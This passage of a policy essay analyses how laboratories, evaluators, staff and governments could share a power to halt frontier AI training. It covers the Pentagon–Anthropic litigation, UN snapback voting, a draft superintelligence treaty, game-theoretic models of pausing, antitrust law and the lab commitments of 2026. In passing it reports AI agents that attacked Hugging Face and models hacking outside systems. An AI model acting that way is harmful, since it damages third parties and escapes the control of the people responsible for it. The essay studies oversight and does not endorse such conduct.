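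Even a legitimate rule against leaks can frighten critics. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had shared with board members a memo criticising the company's security. The company accused him of leaking and denied that his criticism was the reason. He replied that the document he had shared with outsiders contained nothing sensitive. A staff representative would need a written list of people they may discuss evidence with, including a lawyer and the other seat holders, so that the laboratory couldn't treat an ordinary consultation as a leak.

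Leaks in the other direction could expose the representative. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that only the supervisor know the names of internal critics and that only a summary of each decision be published. A threshold signature would also hide the representative's vote from the laboratory if the other seat holders kept any record of the votes confidential.

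## How could governments share the power across borders?

A government can enforce a halt with fines and export controls, which evaluators and staff can't do. But it may also buy the model it regulates, and may use it in war. That would give it reasons to keep the model running, or to object to anyone else having the power to stop it.

The US government took on all of these roles with Anthropic in 2026. In February its military demanded fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models, and in June the government used export controls to force two of them off the market for being too dangerous.

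### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a February 24 meeting at which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

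Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and in early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under one statute was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence that the company could carry out the sabotage described in the memorandum. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on military systems, and cannot see what the military asks the model. The Pentagon also tests each new model before approving it. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely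 abandoned the claim about hidden access and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude in a military operation then under way. Together, the restrictions and the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

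The statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can pose this risk without a hostile motive. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes both sides of the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

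The rulings concern different statutes, so neither cancels the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

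### Halting a model that an army uses

The appeals court was deciding who may sell to the Pentagon, not who may order a halt, but its reasoning would make a shared halt hard to apply to any model in military use. Anthropic could influence Claude only through its training and its contract. A quorum that could withhold renewals would have much more power, because it could switch a model off in the middle of an operation. If built-in refusals create a risk of denying the model's function, an off-switch partly controlled by an evaluator or a foreign government very probably does too, since the statute applies to "any person".

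The Pentagon could therefore refuse to buy any model that a quorum can halt, and a laboratory might have to choose between joining the arrangement and keeping its military contracts. A lawsuit would not help quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's access to AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

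The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, even if its treatment of Anthropic was not. A false stop during an operation could kill soldiers, and an enemy would have a strong reason to try to cause one. One solution would be to exempt finished models running on military servers but keep the power to halt training. Halting training might delay the military's next model but would not disable the one in use.

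A military exemption would need tight limits, or a laboratory could continue a halted project by calling it military work. The exemption could cover only the use of named models, so that further training could still be halted, even in a military data centre. Even with that limit, some of the most dangerous uses of AI would remain outside the arrangement.

Military use also affects how a government would vote. A defence ministry waiting for a new model has a reason to oppose pausing the model's training. Giving the seat to a civilian safety agency would help only if the president or prime minister could not dismiss the agency's head over a vote. A foreign government would not share the ministry's interest in the model, but it might welcome a delay to a rival's project. Giving seats to several governments would make either interest less likely to decide the vote.

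### The same votes with opposite results

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the UN Charter, any decision except on procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Any one permanent member can therefore block new sanctions by voting against them, and any seven members can block them by not voting in favour. If every member votes yes or no, only 848 of the 32,768 combinations of votes, or 2.6 percent, pass a resolution.

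Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to do so. Resolution 2231, which put the agreement into effect at the UN, therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead. Once a participating state reported a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, so any permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution. Diplomats call this procedure "snapback".

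France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process on August 28, 2025. Mishra (2025) reported that the resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned on September 28, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

If those members had voted the same way on a proposal to impose the sanctions afresh, it would have had exactly the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. The default decided the outcome:

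| Question put to the Council | If the vote fails | What one permanent member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Should we impose sanctions? | There are no sanctions | Prevent them |
| Should relief from sanctions continue? | The sanctions return | Restore them, once a participant has reported a breach |

Under the Security Council's rule, any permanent member could block a stop order or refuse a renewal, so neither a system of stop orders nor one of renewals meets the design goal.

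The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is a partial precedent for sharing this power. Its 35 member countries have one vote each, and none has a veto. Under the agency's statute, most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, though a few, including the budget, need two-thirds. In June 2025 the board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its inspection commitments. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not prevent it.

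Powerful countries may accept being outvoted on the board because it can't do much to them. It can report a violation to the Security Council, but it can't shut down an enrichment plant, and any sanctions again depend on the permanent members.

An AI agreement could combine the board's majority vote with snapback's default. If a majority of the governments found a run dangerous, the run would stop automatically unless a larger majority voted to let it continue. No single government could force or block the halt. But the countries with the largest laboratories would have to give up a veto, and they have the least reason to do so.

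Governments have also disputed who may use snapback. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the US government argued that Resolution 2231 named the country as a participant and that leaving had not changed this. Most Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action. An agreement on AI should specify whether a government that leaves keeps its seat.

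Five years later Russia rejected the European attempt as well, according to a United Nations account of the debate. Russia, China and Iran later refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A default can change what the law requires without another vote, but it still relies on governments to obey the law. A chip that stops without a renewal would not depend on their obedience in the same way.

The clause was also due to expire on October 18, 2025, so the Europeans would soon have lost the power if they had not used it. A government whose right to order a halt was about to expire might likewise use it early, on weaker evidence.

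### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for an international halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does, and he is one of their co-authors. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, the treaty limits training by the number of calculations used:

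- **Above 10^24 operations**, the treaty bans training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 operations**, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- **Below 10^22 operations**, training needs no approval.

A lower limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of existing models. The treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Existing models could remain in use, and a technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as training for self-driving cars.

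To check compliance, governments would track newly made AI chips and search for existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A developer seeking approval for a run would disclose its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Other inspectors would interview researchers to check that they were not doing banned work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

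An executive council would govern the treaty. At first it would consist of the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. The technical body would do the daily work, including ordering pauses if a model in training showed worrying behaviour, but either government could veto its decisions. What happens when the two disagree depends on the decision:

| Decision | Result if the United States and China disagree |
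|---|---|
| Starting a run that needs approval | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run already under way | The run continues, if either vetoes the pause |
| Keeping an emergency change to the limits | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | No inspection takes place |

China could therefore stop an American run before it began. But if the run went ahead and the model started behaving dangerously five weeks in, the United States could veto a pause, because the draft does not exempt pauses from the veto. Either country could also veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whose monitoring the treaty protects.

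A small change to the draft would fix the problem with pauses. A pause ordered by the technical body would stand unless both governments voted to lift it. A pause would then need the support of the technical body and at least one government, so neither government could force or block one alone. The technical body could still block a pause by not ordering it, so its independence would matter a great deal. Under the draft, the two governments appoint its director and can dismiss them.

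Adding members to the council would not help while it acts by consensus, since each new member would also have a veto. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the treaty can adapt quickly.

Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues think a halt would only work if it were global. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Still, countries outside the council would be subject to a halt they could not vote on.

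### Is the treaty realistic?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose building up to one in stages, starting with transparency measures. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders. That may be true, but leaders would have to believe the estimate, and experts disagree about it.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments must control its use as well as training. By this reasoning, the draft may already need revision, since OpenAI has released Astra, a model it rated Critical for hacking ability.

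The ban on research is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but consider it necessary, because better training methods would otherwise undermine the limits. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the rate they cite, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. Even so, a research ban might not work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach, and an inspector would have great difficulty finding them.

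Critics also worry that tracking chips and monitoring researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but people who think it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

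Others think the draft is too lenient, since a country that kept its data centres could leave the treaty and start a large training run quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a country that leaves and starts such a run.

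### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to share any power to halt it. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses "Super Intelligence" as President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for the kind of system that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

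*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Before it began, economic officials had discussed warning each other early about threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the US and China also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises.

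The channel resembles a nuclear hotline, which lets leaders explain themselves but gives neither side control over the other's weapons. If an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other, the victim's government could use the channel to ask for a halt, but the first country's government would decide alone whether to order one.

A warning from one government to another could save time. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, although both companies had good reason to cooperate. Rival governments without an agreed contact could take much longer to trace an attack. But a government could invent an incident to slow a competitor, so the government receiving the warning would want to see the logs before pausing a training run or deployment.

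## What would make a party defect, and what would keep it in?

A laboratory might defect by training in secret after agreeing to a joint halt, and a party with a vote might defect by using it to hurt a competitor. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when a party would gain by defecting and how large a penalty would be needed to prevent it.

### Two laboratories

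Suppose two laboratories find signs that their next models could be dangerous, and each must pause or race. Each gets 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A laboratory that pauses alone gets 0, because it loses the market and still faces the danger. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many points a laboratory gets for racing while the other pauses.

| Your choice | The other pauses | The other races |
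|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a laboratory gets 4 points for racing alone, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does 1 point better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Promises don't help, because a laboratory that believes its rival will pause still gains by racing.

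If racing alone yields 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each laboratory wants to do what the other does. If the other will pause with probability p, pausing yields 3p on average, while racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is better when p is above one-half, so two laboratories that both want to pause may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

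Whether laboratories are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think their models are and how much they expect to gain by being first. A laboratory that expects to lose control of its model gains little by being first, so it is probably in a stag hunt. One that trusts its own safeguards is more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, especially if it expects a lead to grow. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If so, a lead of a few months may be worth far more than it used to be.

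The laboratories may also disagree about which game they are in. If a cautious laboratory thinks its rival sees a payoff of 4, it expects the rival to race, so it races too.

A penalty can make pausing the better choice. Suppose inspectors catch a laboratory that races during a halt with probability q, and a laboratory that is caught loses F points. If its rival pauses, racing yields 4 − qF points on average and pausing yields 3. If its rival races, racing yields 1 − qF and pausing yields 0. Pausing is better in both cases when qF is above 1, so F must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 10 if they catch a tenth.

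Real penalties may be too small to prevent defection. If ignoring a pause order were worth $1 billion to a company, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of $360 million for 18 days of defiance would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught.

Laboratories that expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to cooperate. Suppose each pauses whenever danger appears until the other defects, and then races forever. A defector gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If each round matters a fraction d as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 2d/(1 − d), which exceeds the 1-point gain when d is above one-third. But a laboratory that thinks one race will settle everything expects no later losses to offset that gain.

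### A halt that covers everyone

If a quorum can stop both laboratories at once, neither can end up pausing or racing alone. A laboratory deciding how to vote then compares a payoff of 3 if both pause with 1 if both race, whichever game it is in. It could therefore sincerely support a joint halt that it would never start alone. Its refusal to stop alone is poor evidence of how it would vote.

A vote to halt works only if the halt is binding. If a laboratory can keep its machines running after the vote, it must again choose whether to stop, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would vote for the halt and then evade it.

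Laboratories are also rarely in equal positions, so their votes could depend more on their market positions than on the danger. A laboratory about to release the best model might expect 3.5 points from continuing the race, so it would oppose a halt worth 3. A competitor a year behind might expect only 0.5 and support almost any halt.

Rivals outside the agreement make a halt less attractive to everyone inside it. Suppose that, with probability s, an outsider overtakes both laboratories during the halt and leaves each with 0 points. Each laboratory then gets 3(1 − s) points on average from halting, which is more than the 1 point from racing only if s is below two-thirds. That is probably true of a two-week halt but might not be of a two-year one, and larger penalties for members would only encourage them to leave.

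The most important outsiders for an American laboratory are Chinese. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's position shortly after his summit with Xi Jinping, so American laboratories can't count on a matching halt in China.

### Misusing a seat

A party can obey every halt and still abuse its vote. Makers of steel conduit did something similar in 1980, when the National Fire Protection Association was deciding whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The recruits broke no voting rule, but in 1988 the US Supreme Court held that the association's role in writing the code did not make the steel manufacturers immune from antitrust law.

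A laboratory would also be defecting if it voted to halt a competitor's sound run. If the halt applied only to the competitor, the voter could keep training while its competitor could not. Extending the halt to the voter's own similar runs would reduce the temptation, but a laboratory that is far behind may lose very little by stopping, so it is safer to bar laboratories from voting on competitors' runs.

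**Trading votes** is harder to detect. Two laboratories could promise to oppose halts of each other's runs. With five seats and a quorum of three, they would need one more ally to block a halt, and a government might agree in return for something unrelated to AI. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a country rose by 59 percent on average while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. This doesn't prove any particular bargain, but it suggests that votes can earn rewards without a written deal.

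Secret ballots make votes harder to buy, because a buyer can't check how a seat holder voted. They also make it harder to hold seat holders responsible for a bad decision. A sealed record of votes, which only a court or an independent reviewer could open, would preserve some protection against vote buying and some accountability.

**Hiding evidence** lets a laboratory influence every party's vote. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. Independent researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. In AI, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Ignoring a warning differs from concealing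 it, but outsiders with a vote would have been equally unaware of it. The penalty for withholding a log should be much larger than what the laboratory would lose from the halt that log might cause, or a laboratory with bad news will risk withholding it.

A party can oppose a halt more quietly by abstaining, which is easy to blame on illness or a missed message. The rules could transfer a seat to its named deputy after two unanswered calls.

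**State pressure** could affect several seats at once. In the seven-seat example, suppose both laboratories, both evaluators, the staff representative and one of the two governments are American. The US government would then hold one seat and could put pressure on five others. It showed that it can use this kind of power in June, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models, a move the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. Choosing evaluators from other countries would help, although their own governments could also put pressure on them.

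Pressure can also shape the rules before anyone votes. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House in August about a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The government did not publish the framework, and smaller laboratories were unhappy. If the criteria for a halt were also secret, a small laboratory could not tell whether officials had stopped it for safety or to please a larger competitor.

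### Four versions of coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a halt among laboratories. Under this plan, evaluators test leading models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the other developers. The others then pause work on similar models, restrict access to any already deployed, and stop publishing related research. All of them resume once they understand the problem and have adequate safeguards.

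Alaga and Schuett's plan differs from a general moratorium because only a failed test triggers it. They leave open how dangerous a result must be and which models count as similar to the one that failed. Both questions matter to a developer that wants to defect, because it could avoid a halt by arguing that its own model is different.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who checks and enforces the pause:

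| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | One developer can ignore it |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and continue; antitrust law |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everybody's models | The auditor | One organisation has a great deal of power |
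| Legal requirement | A regulator, through fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Legislators have to pass it, unless existing powers are enough |

In the game, voluntary pausing has no formal F. A pausing agreement adds one but relies on competitors to detect violations. An auditor with access to every participant's models raises q. Alaga and Schuett find this version especially promising because it would do a lot of good and developers might accept it. They see voluntary pausing as an intermediate step and would prefer a pausing agreement, with or without an auditor, or a legal requirement.

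None of the four meets the design goal of a shared halt. A mutual auditor acting alone could force a halt by failing a model or prevent one by passing it, and would also control the restart. In a variation with several auditors, any one of them could start a pause for everybody. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer lagging behind might then want to trigger a pause to catch up. If three auditors tested each model and two had to fail it to trigger a pause, no single auditor could force or block one.

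The agreement could also break down at the restart. The other developers will probably want to resume before the one whose model failed. If no law or contract stops them, that developer will have lost time by reporting the problem honestly, and it might keep quiet next time.

### When competitors agree to stop

Antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and this ban could cover a promise by several laboratories not to train or release models. Alaga and Schuett recommended in 2023 that developers get a specialist legal opinion, and thought separate contracts with a third party might avoid the problem.

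Using a third party may not protect the laboratories from antitrust liability. American courts can treat their separate contracts with it as a single agreement among competitors, known as "hub and spoke", if they used the third party to coordinate. Their safety motive is not a complete defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that if competition itself was the danger, Congress had to make the exception.

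In a 1940 antitrust case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal government approval gave them no immunity. Officials' encouragement therefore wouldn't protect a laboratory, even if it made its promise at the White House.

European law is similar but allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the loss of competition. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. A halt to dangerous training looks more like the washing-machine agreement because it is meant to protect the public, but it also limits technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did.

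The legal position remained uncertain in late 2026. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Several routes are safer than a private agreement:

- **Asking for a law.** Competitors may generally lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. If a statute then orders each laboratory to obey a quorum, the laboratories don't need an agreement with each other.
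- **An approved voluntary agreement.** The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for actions under certain agreements that the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose.
- **A business review letter.** The Justice Department can state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

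The design of the seats also affects the legal risk, because an arrangement in which laboratories vote to stop competitors is much harder to defend than one in which independent parties apply published criteria.

### What would keep a laboratory in?

An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed. For example, a laboratory could agree to obey the quorum's halts once developers with 90 percent of the computing used for leading models had done the same. Until then it would have no duty to halt, so it would not risk pausing alone. In the stag hunt this may be all the laboratories need. In the prisoner's dilemma the contract also needs a penalty, because a laboratory could still get a payoff of 4 by racing after everybody had signed.

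Requiring every party to ratify an agreement before it takes effect gives each one a veto, but a low threshold leaves dangerous rivals outside. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It came into force in 1989, less than two years after governments adopted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by all 44 countries it lists and has never come into force because some of them have not ratified it.

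The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments could similarly bar cloud companies and chip makers from supplying laboratories that don't join a shared halt. That would reduce the advantage of staying out, at least for laboratories without their own chips.

A forfeitable bond is money that a laboratory deposits beforehand and loses if it defects. It is easier to collect than a fine, but someone has to decide whether the laboratory broke the rules, and may get it wrong. Suppose a laboratory loses a bond of size F with probability q if it defects and probability e if it is honest. Pausing is better than racing when (q − e)F is above 1. But the laboratory will join only if its average payoff from the halt, 3 − eF, is above the 1 point it gets if both laboratories race.

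If inspections catch a cheater 80 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a compliant party 10 percent of the time, any bond between about 1.4 and 20 points is large enough to deter cheating and small enough to be worth risking. If those rates are 30 and 20 percent, no bond works, because it would have to be above 10 points to deter cheating and below 10 to be worth risking. Accurate inspections therefore matter more than a large bond. Forfeited bonds also shouldn't go to competitors, who would then profit from a false accusation.

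Rich companies may choose to forfeit a bond rather than pause. Alaga and Schuett raise the same concern about contractual fines, although they expect that paying one would severely damage a developer's reputation. A fixed bond would be trivial for some laboratories and unaffordable for others, so it should grow with the size of the run.

Verification raises q, the chance of detection. An increase from 20 to 80 percent would reduce the penalty needed from 5 points to 1.25. Verification also raises p in the stag hunt, because each laboratory can see that the other has stopped. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development. But they would have to report during a halt, since a violation discovered six months later may already have given the defector its lead. They would also need records from cloud operators to detect a run outside the laboratory's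 own data centres.

A staggered restart reduces what a laboratory can gain by cheating at the end of a halt. The laboratories could resume at a tenth of their normal computing and add another tenth after each inspection. If cheating at each step gains a laboratory only 0.1 points, and inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty just above 0.2 points is enough to deter it. Without steps, the penalty would have to be above 2. The inspections would delay harmless work, though, and the method fails if the first tenth is enough to produce a decisive breakthrough.

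These remedies support each other. An assurance contract protects the first laboratory to sign, verification makes a moderate bond effective, and a staggered restart limits the damage if the contract or verification fails. None of them stops a laboratory that is willing to lose its bond. Stopping it would require control over its computers, either through a data-centre operator or through chips that need renewed authorisation to keep running.

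### The promises of 2026

The year's public commitments fit the game fairly well. Laboratories and their staff repeatedly called for joint restraint, but none accepted a penalty for racing.

| When | Statement | What it committed anyone to | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's revised safety policy | Dropped an earlier promise to pause unilaterally | None |
| July | Employees' statement on pacing | Nothing; a request to the US government | Not applicable |
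| September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Loss of reputation |
| September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Controls and audits within each company | None in law |
| November | OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing unless laboratories agree | None proposed so far |
| December | Kaplan's reply for Anthropic | Nothing; an offer to collaborate | Not applicable |

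Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In the game, a laboratory that keeps such a promise gets 0 when its rival races. Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it was part of the company's own policy. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the protest's organisers cited the decision to withdraw it.

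Still, laboratories sometimes pause alone, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. A short pause to fix a security failure can benefit the laboratory itself, so the payoff of 0 is too pessimistic for such cases, though it fits a long pause for the public's benefit much better.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which is the problem the two-laboratory game describes. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some had the authority to promise more, but none committed to stopping anything.

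John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Common knowledge could be valuable in a stag hunt, where each laboratory only needs to believe that the other will probably pause, but it achieves nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

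In September Amodei endorsed pacing AI development, which he distinguished from halting it. Under pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic committed itself only to using outside evaluators. Limiting the speed of progress would need coordination across the industry, and later between governments.

The White House accord followed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company training and deploying leading models should have four layers of control:

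1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Mascellino, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". The outside auditors could raise q, but the accord attaches no penalty, so qF stays at zero apart from any damage to reputation. The accord gives no company or auditor a vote on halting another company's run. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks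 presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

In November Amodei proposed putting some of this into law. One of his five principles calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, and another covers pacing. A law would bind competitors that didn't volunteer and avoid much of the antitrust problem. Amodei called the proposal an early outline, and Anthropic's first steps toward following it were voluntary.

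OpenAI made the proposal closest to a joint halt. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

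A numerical limit could make violations easier to detect, but only if the number tracks the danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. That shift would be especially bad because of the damage a model can do during reinforcement learning.

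### Is pausing a mistake?

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely. This is one company's statement of intent, and no outside party judges when the condition has been met.

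He argues against pausing AI development in general. His argument is much weaker against halting one run on evidence of danger, and he wants developers to be willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The risk from foreign competitors also grows the longer a halt lasts. An arrangement could therefore require more votes to extend a halt beyond a few months, though that would make it easier to restart a run before anyone had fixed the problem.

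Delay could also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a general one-year pause might delay those cures by about a year. Halting one run for two weeks would do far less harm, and researchers could keep using existing models for medical work in the meantime.

A pause also wastes time if nobody can use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Before extending any halt, the seat holders should ask what the laboratory and evaluators will do with the time.

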